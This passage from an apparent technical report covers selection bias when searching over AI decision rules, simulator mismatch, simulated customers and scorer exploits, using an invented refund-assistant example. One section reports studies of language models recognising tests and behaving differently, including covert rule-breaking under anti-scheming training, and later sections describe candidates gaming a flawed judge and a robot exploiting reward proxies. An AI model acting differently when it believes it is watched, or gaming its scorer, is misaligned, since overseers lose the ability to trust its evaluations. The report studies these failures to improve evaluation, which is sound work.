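| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

These values come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper had 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the second row because of a simulation error.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the mistake is believing the estimate.

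### A hundred candidates that are all the same

Suppose a search tries 100 candidates for the refund assistant and none is an improvement. Each succeeds in 70% of scenarios, and the shop scores each on a separate set of 50 scenarios. The standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about 0.70 + 2.51 × 0.065 ≈ 0.86. The same calculation gives the other values here.

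| Candidates tried | Winner's average score, 50 scenarios each | Winner's average score, 500 scenarios each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

(Pass-or-fail scores aren't exactly normal. The exact values in the middle column are up to two points lower.)

Using ten times as many scenarios cuts the bias by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The bias grows more slowly as the number of candidates increases. Averaging search runs with later runs reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The evolved-constitution study counted two search runs among its ten, so it would have kept about a fifth of the bias.

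An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the highest score. In the example with 50 scenarios, a 95% interval around the winner's score would miss the true value of 0.70 in about 92% of searches, because it contains 0.70 only if none of the 100 candidates scores more than 1.96 standard errors too high. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals that do account for this choice.

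The search loop described earlier runs every candidate on the same scenarios, so part of each score's error is common to all candidates and can't affect which one wins. The standard deviation of the remaining error is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total error, where ρ is again the correlation between two candidates' results. With ρ = 0.6 and 50 scenarios, the standard deviation falls from 0.065 to 0.041, and the winner of the 100 equal candidates should score about 0.80 instead of 0.86. In a search over thresholds, ρ may be much higher, which would make the bias smaller still.

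The winner's score still includes the common part. The common part has a standard deviation of 0.050 here, so all 100 scores could easily be five points too high or too low together. The shop can cancel the common part by scoring the current rules on the same batch and subtracting that score from the winner's, but the difference still includes the winner's own luck.

### Shrinking the winner's score

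If the shop knows roughly how much candidates differ in quality, it can correct the winner's score. Suppose true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation s, and each score has standard error e. The best estimate of a candidate's true value is then

m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (observed score − m).

With m = 0.70, s = 0.03 and e = 0.065, the fraction is about 0.18. For a candidate that scored 0.863, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.163 ≈ 0.73. Most of its lead was probably luck, because chance moves scores about twice as much as differences in quality do.

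The formula has no term for the number of candidates. A longer search produces a more extreme winner, and the formula subtracts a fixed share of the winner's lead, however large that lead is. This works only if true values and errors are both normal, errors are independent of true values and of each other, and m, s and e are known.

In practice, s is the difficult quantity to estimate. The shop can estimate s² by subtracting e² from the variance of all the observed scores. But with 50 scenarios per candidate, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.071 if s is 0.03 and 0.065 if every candidate is equally good. With 100 candidates, the shop can measure that standard deviation only to within about 0.005, so it could barely tell the two cases apart. If every candidate is equally good, the right estimate of the top candidate's true score is 0.70.

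Shrinkage can also change which candidate is chosen when candidates have been run on different numbers of scenarios. A score of 0.80 on 50 scenarios shrinks to 0.72, while 0.77 on 500 scenarios shrinks only to 0.75, so the candidate with the lower raw score is the better choice.

Real candidates don't fit the assumption of a normal distribution. LLM rewrites of an instruction are mostly slightly worse than the original and occasionally far worse. Later rewrites are also based on earlier ones, so their mean scores differ. Some methods may work despite this. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that its method had less bias and better intervals than existing methods in tests at Meta, even when the data substantially violated the model's assumptions.

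### The bias in prompt searches

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured selection bias when Qwen models, which are open-weight LLMs, rewrote their own instructions. In each of about 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions. The best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of items, which stayed the same every round. Another 600 items that never influenced the loop gave a close estimate of true accuracy.

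With 16 selection items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, depending on the task and model, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. Under these conditions, a keep-if-better rule overstates improvement even with one new candidate per round. A rewrite that is truly one standard error worse is accepted only when luck more than makes up the difference, so the accepted ones look, on average, 1.53 standard errors better than they are.

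The same thing happened to the validation scores inside GEPA, the prompt search described earlier. These are the gains after 1,000 scoring calls with 16 validation items:

| Task | Gain on the validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

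With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this isn't a criticism of them.

Luck inflated the estimate in both GEPA and MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, but it clearly led to worse choices only in MIPROv2. The larger validation set didn't make GEPA's final prompts detectably better. With a fixed budget, GEPA can test far more candidates on 16 items than on 256, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 searched a largely similar pool of instructions with either set, and the larger set raised its true gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

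Hu and Tang also tried to repair the loops. Shrinking each accepted gain by a factor estimated from the loop's own records largely removed the average bias across all runs with 16 items. Within a single setting, it left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points, because this kind of shrinkage can't correct the error that all candidates share. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final results. It worked better to score the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains.

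### Bounds that cover every candidate at once

Shrinkage relies on a guess about how candidates vary. A uniform bound avoids the guess by limiting the error of every candidate simultaneously, so that it holds for the winner too, however the search chose it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for one candidate, and the union bound adds up those chances over K candidates. This gives the formula used earlier for sizing the checking set. Solved for the error, with 95% confidence and n independent scenarios, it becomes

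ε = √( ln(2K / 0.05) / (2n) ).

With 500 scenarios, the bound depends on K as follows.

| What the bound covers | K | Largest error, ε |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed before anyone sees the scenarios | 1 | 0.061 |
| 100 candidates fixed in advance | 100 | 0.091 |
| Every possible 10-token instruction | About 10^47 | 0.33 |
| Every possible 100-token instruction | About 10^470 | 1.04 |

The second row covers any search over the refund assistant's confidence threshold, which has about 100 settings. It applies even if the search reads the scores, because the list of settings was fixed beforehand. A search that writes instructions after reading transcripts could have written almost anything, so K has to be the number of possible texts. The resulting bound of 1.04 is uninformative because the score is between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 217,000 scenarios.

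The bound has to hold even for a search that picks the luckiest of 10^470 texts, and no LLM searches like that, so an empty bound doesn't mean that the search has overfitted. But the tuning score can't provide a guarantee with this bound, whereas testing one finished instruction on 500 fresh scenarios gives the bound of 0.061 in the first row.

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, get a much smaller bound from the same two steps by assuming more about how the rules are learned. They study a personal assistant that remembers a user's preferences as short statements. Their analysis splits its shortfall from ideal behaviour into three errors. Approximation error is what even the best set of statements would get wrong, generalisation error comes from learning on limited feedback, and optimisation error arises when the update method fails to find the statements that fit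 the feedback best. For L statements and n pieces of feedback, the average generalisation error is at most

L × exp(−2γ² ⌊n / L⌋).

The assistant divides the feedback equally among the L statements, giving each ⌊n/L⌋ pieces, and settles each statement by majority vote. Each piece is independently right with probability ½ + γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given vote is wrong, and the union bound adds these limits over all L statements. K no longer appears in the bound because the assistant settles each statement separately and never compares whole texts. With 500 pieces of feedback that are right 80% of the time, the bound is about 0.001 for 10 statements and 0.22 for 20, and it exceeds 1 for 50.

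The uniform bound limits selection bias, while Gan and colleagues' bound limits how far the chosen harness falls short of the best one available. A small shortfall doesn't show that the chosen harness's score is accurate.

In Gan and colleagues' experiment, an assistant with no stored statements broke 77% of the applicable preferences. With 10 statements it broke 20%, and with 20 to 150 it broke 25% to 27%. They see this as consistent with their theory, in which more statements cover more preferences but leave less evidence for each statement. But the experiment doesn't really test that explanation. They drew all the statements from one fixed pool and repeated entries to fill the longer lists, so the evidence behind each statement never decreased. The repetition or the length of the lists could also have caused the rise.

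### How Netflix compared its launch rules

The same bias affects companies that use past experiments to choose between decision rules. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. A launch rule turns the results into a decision, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in viewing". *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) examines which launch rule would have most improved Netflix's main long-term measure across 123 past tests.

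The naive method applies a rule to each test and adds up the measured gains of the versions the rule picks. This total tends to be too high, because the rule picks each version partly for its luck in the same data used to measure its gain. Running more tests doesn't reduce this bias, since each test adds another partly lucky pick. The bias would shrink only if each test had more users.

The error can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose a rule launches any version that raises a proxy, such as clicks. Its true value is proportional to Λ, the covariance between the real effects of product changes on the proxy and on the long-term measure. The naive estimate is proportional to

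Λ + 2Ω / M,

where Ω is the covariance of the two measures among individual users and M is the number of users per version. Keen users click more and also stay subscribed longer, so Ω can be large even if clickbait persuades nobody to stay. With the default values in Chou and colleagues' simulation, the two terms are equal, and the naive estimate is twice the true value despite a million users per version.

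Their remedy is cross-validation within each test:

1. Split the users at random into, for example, ten groups.
2. Apply the launch rule to nine of the groups to pick a version.
3. Measure that version's gain in the tenth group.
4. Repeat with each group in turn and average the results over all the tests.

Each pick is measured on users whose data played no part in choosing it, so the luck cancels on average. The estimate is still slightly low, because a rule given only 90% of the data picks slightly worse versions. With the simulation's default values, this lowers the estimate by about 3.5%.

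On the real tests, the naive method ranked one new rule far above another, while the two scored about the same under cross-validation. The cross-validated estimate of the gain from the chosen rule was just over 33% compared with the existing one. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Netflix adopted the rule anyway, because the possible gain was large and the change cost little.

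Splitting the data works here because the tenth group supplies real measurements. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model predicts each option's outcome instead. The model is accurate overall but had little data near the option it predicts will do best, so none of that option's predicted benefit is real, even when the data are split.

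### When the search's own settings are tuned

Luck may also have inflated the 33% in another way. Chou and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried a number of other launch rules but omitted them for brevity. Cross-validation corrects the estimate for each rule, but picking the rule with the highest corrected estimate can inflate the result again. The size of this effect is unknown. A p-value of 0.08 implies a standard error of roughly 19 percentage points on the gain. If, for example, they had picked the best of five equally good rules whose estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the winner would look about 10 points better than it was.

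A team that tunes its search method has the same problem. Suppose the shop runs ten searches with different population sizes and prompts for the LLM that proposes candidates. It scores the ten winners on 500 checking scenarios and keeps the best. If all ten have a true success rate of 70%, the one it keeps will score about 73%, or 72% if the winners' results on the shared scenarios have a correlation of 0.6. No search had used these scenarios, but the shop used them to choose between searches. Random seeds, stopping times and revised judge instructions also count as settings if somebody picked them by their results.

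Unequal tuning can make a comparison between methods unfair, just as unequal numbers of drafts did in the constitution study. If a researcher adjusts a new search ten times, they should also adjust the baseline ten times, then test both on a test set they didn't use for any of the adjustments.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse when looking at a single winning score: how good this winner is, and how well the whole procedure works. The second is about the average result on fresh cases if somebody reran the search with new tuning data and used whatever it returned. If the shop picks the best of ten searches, the procedure includes all ten searches and the choice among them, so a direct estimate would have to repeat all of it.

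They propose a less demanding method, SIREN, which starts from the shortlist left by a finished search. It repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases in half, uses one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them, then averages the results. In tests on exam questions in maths and law, the highest score on the whole pool was on average 1 to 3 points above SIREN's reference value. Across 44 comparisons for maths prompts found by random search, that highest score matched the reference only 21 times on whether tuning had helped, while SIREN matched it 42 times.

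Those figures probably exaggerate the bias. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, SIREN gives a candidate that scores 5 points higher only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a winner that really is better than average would also lie above it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference in what each method measures. SIREN's guarantees also assume a fixed shortlist, so they don't cover variation between searches.

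For the release decision, the shop needs only the answer to the first question. If the shop fixes both the rules and the search settings before anyone opens the final set, the score on that set has no selection bias from any layer of tuning, however many searches came before.

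## Rules that fit the simulator and not the world

Evaluating the final rules on a fresh set of scenarios removes selection bias, but those scenarios usually come from the same simulator as the tuning set. If the simulator has the same error in every scenario, both sets contain it, and running more scenarios only gives a more precise estimate of how the rules perform in the simulator, without correcting the error.

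### Customers who accept every refusal

Suppose the simulated customers in the invented refund example never dispute a refusal. The shop's policy requires a refusal in half of all cases. Under candidate A, the assistant reconsiders whenever a customer objects, while under candidate B it reconsiders only if the customer provides new evidence. Neither instruction takes effect in the simulator because nobody objects. A happens to decide 90% of cases correctly and B 89%, so the search picks A.

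Real customers dispute 40% of the refusals that the assistant gets right. Under A's instructions the assistant gives way in half of those disputes, and under B's in 5%. Their expected scores in real use are

A: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.81

B: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.89 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.88.

The search has picked the worse candidate, and a fresh final set from the same simulator would confirm the choice. With 500 new scenarios the shop would measure A's score in the simulator to within about 0.03, and with 50,000 to within about 0.003, but both estimates would centre on 0.90. The shop can find the error only by changing the simulator or testing outside it.

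### Varying the simulator

Robotics engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a robot arm that works in simulation can break itself in the laboratory. A common remedy is domain randomisation. The engineer treats uncertain properties of the simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, as random, and searches for the policy with the best average score over many versions:

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ].

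Here θ is the setting the search changes, ξ is one sampled set of simulator parameters, and the average runs over the distribution the engineer chose for ξ.

The shop could make the dispute rate one of these parameters and draw it uniformly from 0 to 60%. At the average rate of 30%, A would score about 0.83 and B 0.88, so the search would now choose B. The shop doesn't need to know that the true rate is 40%, as long as it simulates disputes at roughly plausible rates.

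A search can only run a finite number of simulator versions, however, and it can overfit to those. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting error the simulation optimisation bias. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average score over n sampled simulators, the bias is

b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of J(θ).

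This bias is never negative, for the same reason that a winner's score is too high on average. In the paper's example, a person in a catapult is on either Mars or Venus and, without knowing which, has to choose the spring setting that gives the lowest average flight. With 30 sampled planets, the best setting looks about 0.9 metres better than the best achievable average, which the paper puts at about 30 metres.

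In this report's terms, the formula describes selection bias across whole simulators instead of scenarios, although the name suggests an error in the simulator. It accounts for the difference between simulator and world only if the world behaves like another simulator drawn from the same distribution.

### A stopping rule based on the optimality gap

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because the true best setting is unknown. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how far a candidate c falls short of the best possible average score:

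G(c) = max over θ of J(θ) − J(c).

The estimate replaces each true average with an average over n sampled simulators:

Ĝₙ(c) = max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(c).

If the search that produced c never used those n simulators, the average value of Ĝₙ(c) is G(c) + b. Neither term can be negative, so a small average estimate means the candidate is close to the best and the bias is small. As n increases, the average estimate shrinks or stays the same.

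Their training method, SPOTA, uses this estimate to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a few simulators, starting with five, and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw new simulators and continue training a copy of the candidate on those. This produces a reference policy. Repeat until there are 20 references.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on that reference's own simulators, with the same random seeds, and record how far the reference is ahead.
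4. If a reference is behind, its training has missed the optimum. Use another reference that does better on that simulator, or record a lead of zero if none beats the candidate.
5. Resample the recorded leads 1,000 times to get an approximate 95% upper limit on their average.
6. Stop if this limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again with a new candidate.

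The references have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. If they still gain little over the candidate, retraining for a particular simulator brings little benefit, and the candidate should work about as well on the next simulator. Each round takes 21 training runs, only one of which produces the policy that engineers would use.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two machines, a tilting plate that keeps a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Each step of a run earned at most one point, and a run lasted up to 2,000 or 2,500 steps. Training stopped at upper limits of 46 points for the plate and 55 for the cart, below the thresholds of 50 and 60. They then ran each policy on the real machines without further training, 40 times on the plate and 10 times on the cart. Policies trained in randomised simulators mostly worked. Policies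 trained in one simulator with the manufacturer's values had solved the simulated tasks, but failed in all but two trials on the real plate and in every trial on the real cart.

These results support randomisation more than they support the stopping rule. The randomised methods transferred in most cases, and they included EPOpt, an earlier method that randomises the simulator but doesn't estimate the gap. An earlier paper, *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (2018), introduced the stopping rule before it was tested on real machines.

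The guarantee also assumes that the real system lies within the sampled range. All policies lost more performance on the real cart than on the plate, and Muratore and colleagues suspect a worn plastic gear, whose effects the simulator left out. Sampling over friction and mass cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Likewise, in the refund example, varying the dispute rate works only if somebody has thought of disputes and written customers who can argue. If the shop varies only the price, the product and the customer's mood, customers in every version will still accept every refusal, and SPOTA could report a tiny gap for candidate A.

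Widening the range can also reduce performance. EPOpt concentrates on the simulators where a policy does worst. In simulated tests, this made performance somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

### Tuning the simulator for real performance

Making the simulator more accurate on average does not necessarily lead the search to better rules. For example, one simulator might reproduce real customers' spelling, tone and choice of products but leave out disputes, while another writes clumsy messages but gets the dispute rate right. The search finds better refund rules with the second, even though the first may predict a customer's next message better.

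Researchers call this objective mismatch, and two recent papers respond by tuning the simulator for the real performance of the policies it produces. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL*, set out the method, and much the same group developed it in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2026). If w stands for the simulator's settings, including its reward, the problem is

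max over w of J_real(π(w)), where π(w) is the policy that scores best in simulator w.

The lower level trains a policy in the simulator. The upper level runs that policy in the real world and adjusts the simulator's parameters, w, to improve the policy's performance there, whether or not the change makes the simulator more realistic.

To adjust w in the right direction, the method needs to know how the trained policy would respond to a small change in the simulator. Training stops where the gradient g of the simulated score is zero. If w moves slightly, the policy has to move so that g stays at zero, which gives

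dπ/dw = −(∂g/∂π)⁻¹ × (∂g/∂w).

The method uses the chain rule to combine how the policy changes with the simulator and how real-world performance changes with the policy, which it estimates from real data. If several simulators lead to equally good policies, the method can choose the most accurate one. The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the policy and the simulator can be updated at the same time, as long as the policy changes faster.

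Anand and colleagues tried the method on simple simulated examples, so its value on a physical system is unknown. The formula also needs a policy that changes smoothly, which rules out written instructions. The shop could still use the idea without gradients by building several versions of the simulated customers, tuning the rules separately on each, and keeping the version whose winning rules decide the most real cases correctly. But those real cases would then have been used to choose the rules, so the final set would need different ones.

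### How simulated customers differ from people

Customers who never argue are an extreme case, but LLMs playing customers do argue less than people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 participants play the customer in τ-bench and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulated customers. When the agent made a mistake, people tended to push back, while simulated customers tried something else without objecting. The simulated customers also showed little real uncertainty and all wrote in much the same style.

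The researchers combined six kinds of agreement into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one concerns the agent's success rates, and one concerns the ratings customers gave afterwards. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In the table below, the success-rate gap is the average difference between the agent's success rate with each customer listed and its success rate with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

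| Who played the customer | Match in writing style | Match in reactions to errors | Success-rate gap | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o wrote least like a person of these three, but agents' success rates with it were closest to their success rates with human customers. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like a person but had the largest gap in success rates. A simulator that sounds realistic may therefore poorly predict how often an agent succeeds with people. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Simulated customers also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% on how human the agent seemed.

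For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play shop customers from the same benchmark. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is only 4.8 points below the simulated average, but the difference within a difficulty level averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

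Some of the first difference is probably luck. The researchers chose those tasks because the agent had failed them five times out of five, and an agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task would fail all five attempts almost half the time. Luck explains much less of the drop from 60% to 39%.

The averages also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A search that uses one style of simulated customer has no data on any of these differences.

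Neither study shows how simulated customers affect a ranking of agents, because each used only one agent. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing the LLM that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The ranking would stay the same if every agent gained those same roughly nine points, but it would change if some agents depended more than others on cooperative customers, as candidates A and B do in the invented example. For a search, whether the ranking changes is the more important question, and answering it would require testing several agents, each with both people and simulated customers.

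Simulated customers can also fail by breaking their own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent, checking only whether it followed its assigned role. In nearly a quarter of the conversations that counted as successes, the simulated user had broken an instruction, and the most common kind of failure barely affected the agent's score. For example, if a customer reveals an order number it was supposed to withhold until asked, the agent gets credit even though it never asked for the number. The shop should check its simulated customers' transcripts for these breaches before it trusts a candidate's lead.

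### Rules that work only when a situation looks simulated

These differences could also let an AI system tell simulated customers from real ones. Several studies from 2025 found that LLMs can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and people reached 0.92. Models and people were both better at spotting tests where an agent carried out a task than chat tests.

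A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning also mentioned being tested more often. The researchers found evidence that this awareness lowered the rate, so the improvement may be smaller in real use.

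A model can also learn a habit that depends entirely on the setting. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) when it believed it was being tested. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

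A search over decision rules could produce a similar split even if no rule mentions a test. Simulated customers write tidy, polite messages and give their order number at once. Suppose that under one candidate rule, the refund assistant decides immediately when a message contains an order number and a clear complaint, and otherwise asks the customer to fill in a form. Nearly every simulated message meets the condition, so the assistant rarely sends the form. Many real customers would get the form and give up. The simulated results barely reflect that problem, so the search won't avoid this candidate, and will prefer it if deciding immediately keeps conversations from reaching the six-turn limit.

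The model inside the assistant might also recognise the simulator on its own. Every candidate's score would then measure the model's behaviour in tests, which may differ from its behaviour in real use. A search could also select the wording that most encourages that test behaviour, for example by making the situation look more like an exam.

The studies described here support this concern only indirectly, because they tested trained models. None tuned the rules around a fixed model to see whether the search favoured rules specific to the simulator. The shop can test its own candidates by replacing the first message in some simulated conversations with one from a real customer, leaving in the spelling mistakes and missing details. If a candidate's lead disappears in those conversations, the lead probably depended on the simulator's style.

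### Solving a simulator or using it as a stand-in

How to use a simulator in a search depends on what the result is for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that reinforcement learning researchers confuse two uses. One is solving the simulator itself, as when a program searches for the best Go player. The other is using the simulator in place of a setting where the system will learn while in use and every mistake has consequences.

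| | Solving the simulator | Standing in for learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the environment | As many as the computer can run | One |
| Returning to an earlier state | Allowed | Impossible |
| Trials with bad settings | Discarded | Part of the cost |
| Measure of success | The best policy found | Reward earned throughout learning |

A method can work well for solving a simulator and badly for learning in the real world. If an agent learns a good policy and then gets worse, a researcher who only needs to solve the simulator can save the best version and ignore the decline. A factory whose controller got worse in the same way would have to bear the effects. In one experiment, a learning method called PQN quickly mastered a small video game with 128 copies running at once, but was much slower with a single copy. Ordinary tuning causes the same problem less visibly. A researcher tries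 many settings, discards the failures and reports the best one, although a system that learns in use would have suffered the consequences of each failure.

The refund search finds fixed rules in a simulator for use elsewhere, a third case that Vandergrift and colleagues set aside. During the search, the shop can run parallel copies, repeat scenarios and discard bad candidates. But if the assistant kept adjusting its rules after release, the shop would also have to evaluate the adjustment process in one continuous run, counting the customers the assistant treated badly along the way.

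### Four stand-ins in a robot's training

Besides the score and the simulator, other parts of a search also stand in for something else. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid robot and finds four kinds of stand-in that diverged from the goals they represented.

| Stand-in | Goal | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for matching the commanded speed | Standing still when told to | Drifting at 0.2 m/s still earned 85% of the reward, and the robot crept forward | A penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s |
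| Average joint error, which decided when training got harder | Lifting one leg | The average stayed below 0.07 radians, well inside the limit of 0.25, while the main hip joint missed by about 1 radian | Use the largest error, and check that the foot has left the ground |
| Share of robots that fell after a push | Staying upright when disturbed | A push of 0.5 m/s from one side felled 88%, and one of 2.0 m/s felled 50% | Push each robot at a random moment |
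| A hand-written leg-lift motion to copy | A skill that the robot can perform | The motion put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 m to the side of its supporting foot | Lean the supporting leg by about 20° |

The push test had the same flaw as the simulation with customers who never argue. The program started all the robots together and pushed them after the same delay, so every push came at the same point in the stride. Simulating more robots would have made the figure more precise, but it would still have been wrong. With random timing, pushes of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s knocked down 3%, 27%, 35% and 47% of the walking robots. The shop would make the same mistake if all its simulated orders were three days old.

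A search sometimes can't correct the assumptions it starts from. For the leg-lift motion, Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none made the robot stand on one leg, because no policy could follow the motion without falling. The test for whether to make training harder also had no influence on when training advanced, because the program raised the difficulty seven times and never held it back.

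A robot can also score well overall despite an obvious fault. When the reward stopped penalising waist movement, the robot kept its waist twisted at the 45° limit throughout, yet it earned a higher reward and fell less often than the corrected version. All these results come from a single training run by one independent researcher, entirely in simulation, so they show what can go wrong but not how common each fault is.

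### Judging simulated rules with new groups of people

A direct way to test rules tuned on simulated people is to try them on real people who played no part in building the simulator. Koster and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* for rules that divide money among members of a group.

In their game, players receive unequal amounts of money and choose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule decides how much each player gets back. The study worked as follows:

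1. People played the game under redistribution rules that humans had designed.
2. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how these people played.
3. Reinforcement learning tuned a new redistribution rule to win the votes of the simulated players.
4. New groups of people played under both the new rule and a human-designed one, then voted for the one they preferred.

The new rule won the majority vote. It partly made up for players' unequal starting amounts and gave little back to those who contributed little. The rule was a neural network, which is a broader kind of rule than the thresholds and instructions discussed so far, but the evaluation would work for those too. Votes were the measure both in the simulator and with people, so the final step tested for simulator error without also changing the measure. The voters were also new, so the rule could not have fitted their individual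 habits.

The test used new participants, recruited online, but they played the same game for small sums. It therefore gives little evidence about how the rule would work in a real economy, where people can leave, lobby or hide income. Majority support also doesn't show how the rule treats the minority who voted against it.

The group later applied a similar method to a harder problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster et al., 2025). In the game they studied, a planner repeatedly hands out a shared resource and players decide how much to give back. If they return too little, the resource runs out. The researchers trained simulated players on human behaviour, then trained a planner to maximise the players' total gains. With real people, the planner produced larger gains than the standard rules it was compared with.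 It was more generous when the resource was plentiful, and it temporarily gave less to players who had kept too much.

The researchers then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. It performed about as well as the neural network, and players liked it better. The planner's training rewarded total gains and did not measure whether players understood or liked the rule, so only the test with people could reveal that advantage.

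The shop could run a small version of this test before a staged release. It would recruit people to play customers in their own words, assign each person at random to the old or the new rules, and have the auditors judge the decisions without knowing which rules produced them. People cannot repeat the same random choices under both sets of rules, so the shop would need the larger sample size given earlier for separate scenarios.

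## Rules that satisfy the score and not the task

A scorer can make the same mistake about real customers as about simulated ones. A candidate that benefits from the mistake then scores well with both groups while doing the job badly. The search keeps whatever scores highest, so it can find such mistakes without looking for them. Once it tries a candidate that the scorer greatly overrates, it usually bases later candidates on that one.

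### Why a longer search can end with worse rules

Suppose 2% of the candidates in the invented refund search exploit a defect in the judge. Each of these scores 0.98 but has a true value of 0.20. For all other candidates, the score equals the true value, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The search draws candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score.

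| Candidates tried | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.96 | 0.28 |

With ten candidates, the chance that none is an exploit is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817, and the best of ten sound candidates is worth about 0.777 on average. If there is an exploit, it wins, because sound candidates almost never reach a score of 0.98. The winner's average true value is therefore 0.817 × 0.777 + 0.183 × 0.20 ≈ 0.67.

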